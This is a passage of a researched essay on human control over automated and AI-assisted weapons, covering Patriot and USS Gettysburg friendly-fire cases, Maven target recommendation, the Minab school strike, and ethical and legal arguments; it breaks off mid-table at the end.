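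On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reports that the Patriot crew received no reply to their IFF query and launched a missile, in line with their rules for self-defence. The engagement had a human in the loop, at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

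The computer's criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The Tornado fit them as it began its descent. The inquiry board wanted tighter criteria based on the weapons Iraq was likely to use, which would have reduced false alarms but made the system more likely to miss an unexpected missile.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, an Australian Army article, says the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after the computer classified it. The longer figure may include the missile's flight and some time before the crew began to consider firing. The British board thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. But the crew believed a missile was coming for them, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early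 and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats, but not Iraqi ones or how to recognise false alarms.

Two separate IFF problems left the Tornado without the usual protection. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but it did not have the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's equipment also had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The Mode 1 codes could have helped only if the fault affected Mode 4 alone, not if the transponder had lost power completely. The aircrew had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they had to know about the fault to use it.

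The battery was also cut off from other sources of information because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew had the authority to reject the computer's label, but they had little evidence to check it against. The board thought that more information would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

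The following month, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A 2004 *Washington Post* article in the AI Incident Database reports US Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Having three groups of people involved adds little protection if they all depend on the same misleading track.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army after these losses, thought the Army had misunderstood the operators' job. Automation had turned them into supervisors of a computer, but their training still consisted largely of procedural drills. He argued that crews trusted the system too readily, and that knowing when to distrust it takes more expertise than routine operation does. The British findings on crew training support him, but they also suggest that expertise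 alone would not have been enough, since an expert in that battery would still have lacked the IFF codes and information about the wider airspace.

### The jets coming home to the *Truman*

In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which was defending the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea, fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets within about a minute. Both were returning to the carrier, and the *Gettysburg* had mistaken the first for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The first jet's crew survived by ejecting just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The *Gettysburg* also identified a third jet as a target but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

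The Navy's investigators treated the shooting as the captain's decision, so removing automatic firing would not have prevented it. According to their findings, quoted at length in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew had lost most of its ways of recognising friendly aircraft. The ship's IFF equipment failed intermittently without the people on watch knowing. Link 16, the data network through which friendly ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been unreliable. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. Observers on the *Gettysburg* believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and the crew had labelled the two jets "unknown".

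If the IFF equipment had been working, the ship's missile system might have blocked the captain's mistake. According to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a post on the naval blog Station HYPO, the system automatically sends an encrypted query before every shot and will not fire at an aircraft that answers correctly. The Navy has not confirmed this in its published findings. Such a lock can stop a wrong shot faster than a person can, but it fails if either the ship's IFF or the aircraft's transponder is broken. A crew that relies on the lock without knowing about the fault may also become less careful.

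The arrangements for stopping the engagement also failed. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But Air Force Times reports that for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to stop. Even a prompt order might have come too late for the first jet. In American air-defence terms, "cease fire" lets missiles already in flight continue, while "hold fire" requires the crew to prevent them from hitting if possible, so anyone supervising an automatic weapon would need to know which of the two their button does.

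The *Gettysburg* had been with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The causes listed in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) include too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a superior or colleague is about to make a mistake. A second person adds little protection if they have doubts but don't voice them.

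The investigators also judged this captain by a stricter standard than their predecessors had applied in 1988. They measured his decision against all the information available to him and called it wrong and "neither responsible nor prudent". The 1988 inquiry found that the captain of the *Vincennes* had acted prudently given what his crew told him. Under the later standard, it would have had to count against him the aircraft's steady climb, which the ship's own consoles showed. Anyone comparing the inquiries' conclusions therefore has to check which standard each one used.

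### Why accidents do not give an error rate

Inquiries are good at showing how a failure happened. The Navy could make an IFF query follow its target, and the RAF could fit a warning for a failed transponder, without knowing how often either problem occurred. Choosing between manual and automatic firing is harder because it depends on how often each leads to a wrong shot or a missed attacker.

Calculating an error rate requires counting the occasions when an accident could have happened, as well as the accidents. A Patriot battery that shoots down one friendly aircraft has an error rate of 1% if it tracked 100 that looked equally suspicious, and 0.01% if it tracked 10,000. According to Air Force Times' account of the investigation, Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times before the *Gettysburg* fired. Dividing one accident by 200 attacks would give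 a rate of 0.5%, but friendly aircraft landed on carriers in the area far more than 200 times, and each landing was also a chance to fire on one by mistake. Neither the rate per attack nor the rate per landing would measure how an automatic system would have done with the same tracks.

Engagements that crews avoided rarely become public, and the *Vincennes* inquiry mentions some only as background. The day before the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, USS *Halsey* warned away an Iranian F-14 that looked threatening. In June 1988, USS *Halyburton* ordered a British Airways flight to turn, which brought it dangerously close to another airliner. The inquiry also describes an engagement that April in which USS *Wainwright* damaged an Iranian military aircraft that had ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching. The crew of the *Vincennes* relied on much the same evidence in July. These cues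 would look worthless in a study limited to accidents and reliable in one limited to successful interceptions.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) makes the common argument that automatic weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where sensors can more easily tell targets apart, but that ground combat needs human judgement. In these cases, however, the airliner was in an established airway, the Tornado was following the published procedure for returning to its base, and the Super Hornets were approaching their own carrier. Telling targets apart may well be harder on a city street, as Ramos says, but structured airspace helps only if the weapon or its crew has the flight plans and can match them to the radar tracks.

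Ramos also describes a mistake he made as a platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Intercepted radio messages, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. This happened even though he had more human observers than the Patriot crew had.

### Drones that continue after the link fails

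Some Ukrainian drones have software that can take over for the last kilometre of an attack. Horowitz told Schneider that these drones may carry a library of permitted targets to compare with the camera image. Some pilots instead control their drones through a fibre-optic cable that unreels for kilometres. The cable is immune to radio jamming but can be cut.

A drone flying at 100 km/h covers a kilometre in 36 seconds. In that time, a vehicle moving at 30 km/h travels 300 metres and may pass others that look like it. The term "last-mile autonomy" covers both software that only follows the vehicle the pilot picked out and software that, if it loses that vehicle, looks for another that matches its library. In the first case, the pilot has chosen the target, much as he would for a fire-and-forget missile. In the second, the software chooses a new target and nobody can stop it.

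It is well established that such drones exist, but not how well they work. Horowitz gives no figures for how often the software takes over or what it hits. Manufacturers advertise improved hit rates, but these mean little without the number of launches, the amount of jamming and the number of attacks on the wrong object. A buyer could learn almost nothing about software that has to find a target from a hit rate that included only drones whose pilots had already lined up a clear one.

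Ukrainian units also use small interceptor drones against the propeller-driven attack drones that Russia sends at its cities and power stations. A pilot usually steers the interceptor by video, and some makers offer software that steers the last part of the chase. Attack drones have nobody on board, so hitting a friendly one by mistake destroys a machine but kills no crew, while letting an attacker through may kill people on the ground. This makes automatic interception easier to justify than automatic fire at something that might be an airliner, as long as the software can distinguish a drone from a light aircraft or a helicopter. A maker could test this by flying its interceptor in airspace that contains all three and publishing the mistaken attacks along with the hits.

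## AI that proposes targets in exercises and in war

Phalanx and Patriot classify objects that a radar has just detected. Decision-support software works earlier in the engagement, searching stored and incoming information for possible targets. A person still approves each attack, so there is a human in the loop.

### From sensor data to a proposed target

Palantir, a software company, makes the best-known American system, the Maven Smart System. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries an investigation by Bloomberg. "Kill chain" is the military's name for the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A proposal usually develops like this:

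1. Sensors and analysts supply satellite and drone images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and database entries on known military sites.
2. Image-recognition software marks objects such as missile launchers, and other software groups reports about the same place.
3. The system ranks the candidates by the commander's priorities.
4. It suggests a weapon, and an aircraft, ship or battery to fire it.
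5. People review the proposal, and a commander approves or rejects it.

When software proposes a mobile launcher as a target, the evidence may be minutes old, and the main risk is that the software has mistaken a lorry for a launcher. When it proposes a fixed site, it may be repeating a label that an analyst entered years ago. Suppose 1% of the sites in a database change use each year and nobody updates the entries. After seven years, about 6.8% of the entries would be wrong (1 − 0.99⁷), and faster software would not correct those errors.

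A reviewer can check four things before an attack:

| Check | What the reviewer needs | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the object | An image or report that did not produce the label | He sees only the label |
| Age of the source | The date when someone last examined the place | The screen shows when the entry reached the system |
| Nearby civilians | Recent images, public maps, knowledge of daily routines | Nobody with this job takes part |
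| Choice of weapon and timing | An estimate of the damage, and alternatives | The estimate assumes that the label is right |

The order matters, because a well-chosen weapon can't make up for a wrong label. An accurate missile will hit the wrong building accurately.

### Experiment 3

The US Air Force tested software of this kind in Experiment 3, which its 805th Combat Training Squadron ran at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada from 4 to 13 June 2025. *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation* (Henley, 2025) is the official account. Teams in a simulated battle practised dynamic targeting, which means attacking targets that nobody had planned for. An application built within Maven recommended courses of action in real time, while the operators worked out their own without relying on it. Observers recorded how the two sets of plans differed. The lead planner, Captain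 Abby Brown, said the squadron had designed the scenario to test the accuracy of the recommendations more than their quantity.

This was a sensible arrangement, because a machine cannot sway operators who reach their own answer without it. But Henley gives no times, error rates or number of participants. She reports only that the differences highlighted people's complementary strengths, such as intuition and experience. Fletcher, in an article for Defense News, described the people's information as more accurate, which Henley's account does not support. A record of disagreements does not show who was right, but the organisers of a simulation know what every object is, so they could have scored both sides. According to AFCEA's *Air Force Experiments With AI To Advance the Kill Chain*, the squadron planned a full report for Air Force leaders, and any such scores would belong there.

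### Faster plans in the later exercises

A parallel series, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), produced more figures. The first sprint, in April 2025, set the format. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes how serving personnel spent two weeks in Las Vegas working with company and Air Force programmers on software for battle-management decisions.

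In the second sprint, that August, software produced recommendations in less than 10 seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people alone, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The Department of War reported that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need nearly 17 hours to review one program's output from that hour, so the software would also have to select the few he saw.

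The department described the software's accuracy as on par with people's, but in one case only 70% of its recommendations were valid. Officials estimated that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives a more measured account than the official announcement. Hallucinations are plausible answers that the software has made up, and a hurried reviewer can easily miss them.

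Smith (2026) reports in *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint* that Canadian and British operators joined the third sprint. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, software in that sprint produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of those from the best system were viable. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable.

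The comparison is between the best machine and typical people. Counting options may also favour software, since a hundred slight variations on one sound plan would all count as viable. If trained operators did get more than half their plans wrong, either the task was unusually hard or the scoring rewarded things computers check well, such as fuel and timing. The figures for the software come from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that led the sprints. Before trusting the comparison, a reader would want to know whether independent experts scored the plans without knowing which ones a machine had written.

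In 2026 the Air Force and Space Force combined several AI tools in a larger two-week exercise called MASH, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Ohlund's conclusion that different tools can work together to speed up the kill chain. Producing plans quickly is useful, but an officer's main job with such software would be to catch bad plans, and the published figures do not measure how well officers do this.

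### Twenty people and two thousand

Kahn and colleagues repeat a claim from a 2024 report by Probasco that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to cut the time it needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. According to the report, the corps's twenty people performed about as well as the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which needed more than 2,000 people.

"Comparable performance" could mean that both cells handled the same number of targets a day, attacked equally quickly after detecting a target, or chose the right target equally often. One cell could match the other on the first two measures and still choose the wrong target three times as often.

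The headcounts may not be comparable either. The 2003 figure includes support staff, and Maven's operators also depend on people outside their cell, including the analysts who maintain the databases and the Palantir employees who keep the software running. Sensors and communications also improved over those two decades, so Maven may not account for the whole reduction.

Suppose nevertheless that both cells handled 100 targets a day. The cell in 2003 would have spent 20 working days of human labour on each target, and the new one a fifth of a day, or about an hour and a half. If the missing labour was retyping coordinates and telephoning other offices, there is no reason to restore it. But if some of it came from people who looked at photographs and asked questions, the new cell has also lost checks. The Army could find out by giving two cells the same simulated targets, some of them wrong,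 and counting both the errors and the people at every stage.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel has used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected fighters. Early reports claimed that Lavender generated possible targets and operators then had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect. Citing a 2024 report by Dwoskin, they argue that how Israel used Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted under its rules of engagement.

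Both accounts could be partly true, because they concern different decisions. The required confidence determines who is put on the list, and the time allowed for review affects who is then removed. Suppose commanders accept anyone who is at least 90% likely to be a fighter, given the evidence. Even if the estimates are accurate, up to about 100 in every 1,000 people on the list would not be fighters. An officer could spend an hour on each file and, under that rule, still have no reason to remove them unless he found new evidence. A stricter rule would help only if the estimates are sound or someone has time to find the errors in them.

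Even if commanders' rules explain how Israel used Lavender, that does not show how long officers spent on each person. Records of when the officers opened each file, what they looked at and when they decided would settle the question.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

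One of the buildings hit that morning was the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, a group that monitors conflicts, identified 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to Outlook India's *US Strike On Iran School In Minab*. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168.

There is strong evidence that the missile was American. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile Iran does not have. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility or released the investigation, so most of what is known about its findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

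Those officials trace the mistake to an old record. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. Officers at Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, then worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

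The reports differ on what the reviewers could see. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But imagery of that age would date from around 2019, when commercial images already showed the playground. Either the imagery was older than reported, or it showed signs of a school that nobody recognised. A warning about the date might have been enough if the imagery was older, but recognising the signs would have required someone to look more carefully.

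The label was already wrong before Maven's known role began, when the old entry went into the system with other possible targets. The site was then among those recommended for the first day. Staff had spent hours preparing such lists in earlier conflicts, but with Maven they did much of the work in several minutes. According to the Los Angeles Times, officials involved in the investigation said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound, a kind of automation bias that the aircraft-identification experiments did not test. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

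The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN reporting that gives a rather different account. Three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If an alert appeared for this site, the software gave the necessary warning and people dismissed it. If the alerts appeared in a program the reviewers did not use, the reviewers may never have seen them. The two failures need different remedies, and the public evidence does not show which one occurred.

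The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* are right that the error started with people, since the label was wrong years before the war. But without the software, staff might have prepared a shorter target list for the first day, and they might have left the school for later or examined it more closely. The school might equally have been near the top of a list compiled by hand, because the Guard's naval forces were a high priority.

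Other checks had also weakened. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm reduction teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Their review was routine but not compulsory, and officials do not know whether it would have caught the mistake. Reviewers would at least have asked who was using the building now, which the target list did not show. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, so poor aim is an unlikely explanation. It also noted that the attackers could have struck at night, when a school would be empty.

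The most important unknowns concern this target. Investigators have not disclosed whether Maven ranked the site highly or just listed it with the rest, which images the reviewers opened, how long they spent on them, or whether anyone dismissed an alert. Semafor reports that Maven also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude, but no public information shows whether one contributed to this proposal. Bloomberg's sources counted two missiles, while the Associated Press found that nobody had established how many hit the school.

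*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported that officials intended to withhold the investigation's report until after the elections at the earliest. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force its release.

### When approval becomes nominal

A person's approval is nominal if they would have approved any proposal, and this can happen even when they are diligent. If the one remaining member of Central Command's civilian-harm team had to review 1,000 targets in a twelve-hour day, he would have 43 seconds for each. The former team of ten would have had about seven minutes per target, enough to open a recent photograph and a public map but not to request new images. The real planners had more than one day, but the example shows how quickly a required check can become nominal.

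Several stages of review do not necessarily catch more errors. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders may all see a target before the launch crew does. If six reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing an error, fewer than 2% of errors would get past all of them. If all six relied on the same database entry, the chance of missing a mistake in it could stay close to 50%, or be much higher if the entry looked convincing. Reviewers may also look less carefully because they assume the others have checked. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

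Planners attacking a fixed building can usually set their own pace, unlike a ship's crew under missile attack. They can have reason to hurry, as American planners did when they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond. But a commander can still drop a doubtful building from the first day's list and keep the rest. If his staff have time to check only 300 of 1,000 targets, he can attack just those 300.

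### Whether faster analysis leaves more time for review

Supporters of these systems can reply that preparing a target by hand used to consume the time that people needed for checking it. If software does the preparation, they can spend longer on judgement. The argument is sound as far as it goes. Let S be the staff hours available, N the number of targets, and a the hours that staff spend preparing each one. The time left to review each target is

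r = S/N − a

With 500 staff hours, the result depends on how many targets the commander wants:

| | Targets | Preparation per target | Left for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 100 | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| With software, same list | 100 | 6 minutes | 4 hours 54 minutes |
| With software, longer list | 1,000 | 6 minutes | 24 minutes |

In this example the staff could review about 450 targets for an hour each, more than four times as many as before. The faster system allows more careful review than the slow one did if the list is shorter than that, but leaves less time per target if it is longer.

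Software can also do some of the checking. A Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, carried by NDTV, describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public sources such as Google Maps and pass any anomalies to a person. After the strike on Minab, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but we can't judge how reliable the check is without the number of targets, false alarms and missed errors. If CNN's account is correct, commanders would also have to stop people from bypassing the alerts.

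The armed forces could use their own records to settle much of the argument over whether faster analysis has improved human review or made approval nominal. For each proposed target, the system should record when the proposal arrived, when each reviewer opened it, which images they viewed and how old the images were, which alerts they dismissed, and when and why they approved or refused it. After the attack, an assessor should record what the object really was. If review has improved, reviewers should be spending at least as long on each target as they did before their units adopted Maven, and they should be opening more recent evidence. If approval has become nominal, review times should shrink as the daily list grows, and dismissed alerts and mistaken attacks should become more frequent on the busiest days.

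A low refusal rate would not prove anything by itself, because people should rarely need to refuse good software's proposals. In an exercise, the organisers could test the reviewers by putting 50 false targets, such as old bases that have become schools or clinics, into a list of 1,000 and varying how long the reviewers have to check it. They would then know how many of the false targets the reviewers caught at each pace, and how many genuine targets they rejected.

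## Moral arguments for a human decision, and the rules in force

Records and tests of this kind would show how many mistakes human reviewers catch, but not whether people should let a machine decide whom to kill, even if it made fewer mistakes than a person would. Philosophers have argued about this second question since the 2000s, and governments have spent more than a decade trying to agree on rules.

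Two cases help test the arguments. In the first, a missile is flying at a warship, and the ship's gun is in automatic mode. In the second, a drone has lost its radio link while searching a village for enemy fighters, and its camera shows someone on foot carrying something long and thin. Nobody can intervene in time in either case, so the main difference is whether the weapon would destroy a missile or kill a person.

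### Who is to blame for a machine's crime

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. Sparrow considers who could take the blame for the machine, and rejects each candidate:

- The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. The more it learns and decides for itself, the less they can predict what it will do. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
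- The commander sent the aircraft into battle, but he did not choose the target and could not have foreseen the choice.
- The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing.

Sparrow argues that people can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such a weapon is wrong. He compares it to using child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but are too young to take full blame.

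An obvious reply is that the commander is answerable for the decision to launch. Horowitz told Schneider that American policy and law require human responsibility for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous one. But Sparrow had anticipated this reply, arguing that even if a rule makes a commander answerable for something he could not have foreseen, that does not make it fair to blame him.

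Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller give a better reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They argue that what matters most is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate how companies design and build it. Suppose tests show that a drone wrongly attacks a civilian once in every 1,000 attacks, and a government accepts that rate. If the drone then kills a farmer, the officials who accepted the rate have to defend it, even if nobody committed a crime. But if the true rate was one in 50 because the manufacturer had skipped tests, the manufacturer is to blame.

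This works for a weapon that engineers have tested in conditions like those where it will be used. Sparrow's argument is stronger when the weapon keeps learning after testing, or when a commander uses it in conditions the tests didn't cover. His premise is also very demanding. A shell with an undetectable fault can kill a family without anyone deserving blame, yet few people conclude for that reason that all artillery is unjust.

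Destroying the missile wrongs nobody, so the problem of blame arises only if the gun hits something else. In the village, it arises if the person on foot was a farmer carrying a spade. Even then, Sparrow's gap doesn't exist if the officer who launched the drone knew that its software confused spades with rifles. The gap exists only if everyone involved behaved reasonably and the drone still did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

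### Death by algorithm

Another objection would remain even if someone could always take the blame. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, a person can recognise an enemy as a human being and decide to spare him, while a machine only matches a pattern and so treats its victim as an object. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", according to NDTV.

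Critics reply that victims of war have never received this kind of consideration. A bomber crew at night does not think about each person below, and a soldier firing a mortar may never see whom he hits, so the objection seems to condemn much of ordinary warfare too. Requiring a human decision could also lead to more deaths. If soldiers wrongly killed 20 civilians in 1,000 attacks and machines killed five, insisting on soldiers would mean 15 more deaths, and the victims might not think their dignity was worth it.

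Defenders of the objection can answer that the bomber's crew at least chose that place on that night and could have turned back, and that a bad old practice does not excuse a new one. But neither answer is a reason for dignity to outweigh 15 lives. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes such weapons, reviewed the arguments in 2019 and advised campaigners not to rely on dignity alone.

The dignity objection applies fully in the village but not in the first case, since a missile has no dignity to violate. It also applies when an officer approves an attack on a named person without opening the file, because he has not considered that person's life either. Having a human in the loop is therefore not enough to meet the objection.

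### Machines that might obey the law better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, which would be a moral reason to use them. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is certain. It would not act out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge. It also would not distort evidence to fit expectations, as the Navy's doctors thought the crew of the *Vincennes* had done.

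Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. About one in ten said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting them or needlessly destroying their property. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

His design includes an "ethical governor", software that reviews each decision to fire before the robot can use its weapon. The governor first checks whether any rule, such as the protection of hospitals, forbids the attack, and then whether the robot's orders require it to attack this kind of target. If the attack passes both checks, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon or firing position that would reduce it. The robot holds fire unless the attack passes every step.

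This software will approve attacks it should reject if it receives the wrong facts. A computer can easily apply the rule "do not attack anyone who is surrendering", but it first has to recognise surrender. Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, has long objected that no sensor can reliably tell a civilian from a fighter who wears no uniform, and that the law has no definition precise enough to program.

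Arkin also chose a comparison that favours machines. A pilot flying a drone from another continent has no reason to fear for his life, so much of the advantage comes from removing the soldier from danger, which does not require an autonomous weapon. Unlike one frightened soldier's mistake, a software flaw may be present in every copy. Arkin does not claim that today's machines are good enough, and he has supported a moratorium until they can match human conduct.

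An army could test his claim with recordings of several hundred real scenes in which it later became known who was a fighter. It would show them to soldiers, remote pilots, pilots with software that highlights weapons, and the software alone, then count each group's wrongful shots and missed fighters.

Arkin's argument is strongest in the case of the missile, because the gun can react faster than any sailor and does not have to judge anyone's intentions. Even there, it depends on correct information, which the Patriot crew of 2003 did not have. His argument is weakest in the village, where the drone would have to tell a rifle from a spade, a fighter from an armed shepherd, and an advancing fighter from one who is surrendering.

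### Two conditions for meaningful human control

The principle of meaningful human control requires people to keep enough understanding of a weapon's use, and enough influence over it, to be held responsible for it. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013, and many diplomats liked it because it left open how much control was enough. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

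They started from a philosophical theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if it comes from a process in them that responds to reasons, and if that process is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this to a machine and the people around it, and arrive at two conditions:

- Tracking: the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a good reason not to attack appears, the weapon's behaviour should change.
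- Tracing: it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands what it can do, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Having a person press a button is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet either condition. If an operator tossed a coin to decide whether to fire at each track, the weapon would fail the tracking condition because it would not respond to any reason. The 2003 Patriot battery failed both conditions even though its crew approved the launch, because the computer's criteria were too broad and the crew's training had not prepared them for false alarms.

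The ship's gun could meet both conditions. It satisfies tracking if it fires only at objects that fly like missiles and holds fire for friendly aircraft, and it satisfies tracing if the captain knows its settings and chose to switch it on. The same gun would fail tracking if someone chose bad settings or left it on while helicopters were returning. The village drone fails tracking unless it can respond to people who are surrendering, people who are wounded, and children. It may also fail tracing, because the officer who launched it would have to know how often it fails to do so in similar villages.

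A sceptic can object that the conditions are hard to measure, and that people disagree about which reasons are relevant. A weapon could track its commander's reasons perfectly when those reasons are cruel. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven exclude that case in theory by requiring moral reasons, but somebody still has to tell engineers what those reasons are. The conditions are more useful as a list of questions for an inspector than as a specification. The inspector could show the system a target with one morally important fact changed, such as a raised white flag, and see whether the system behaves differently.

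### The supervisor as crumple zone

Sparrow feared that nobody would be to blame, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks institutions are more likely to blame the nearest person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. A human supervisor with little real control can take the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

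One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had mostly been monitoring suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand and made serious errors. Elish argues that the attention to those errors obscured the role of the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice and then disconnected when flying was most difficult.

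Some supervisors ignore clear evidence, so they are not always scapegoats. An officer who could have opened a photograph and did not bother deserves some of the blame. Inquiries can also look beyond the operator, as the British board did when it criticised the Patriot's criteria and the crew's training. Elish's warning applies most strongly where the designers knew beforehand that the supervisor would not have time to check.

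An officer with seven seconds to veto a ship's gun could be blamed for a mistake they had little chance to prevent if the target turns out to be a friendly jet. So could someone who has to supervise twenty drones over a village once their links are working again. A fair rule would assign blame according to the time, information and authority each person had. Under this rule, blame would often fall on whoever decided how many drones the operator should supervise, rather than on the operator.

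### What the laws of war require

The laws of war impose three main duties on an attacker: to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and to take feasible precautions to protect them (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties most fully. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

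*Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objects. If it is unclear whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to treat him as one. Attackers also may not target soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for weighing the two. Whether an attack breaks the rule depends on what the attacker expected with the information he had, so a bad outcome alone does not prove a violation.

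*Precautions* include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

| Duty | Missile flying at a warship | Person on foot in a village |
|---|---|---|
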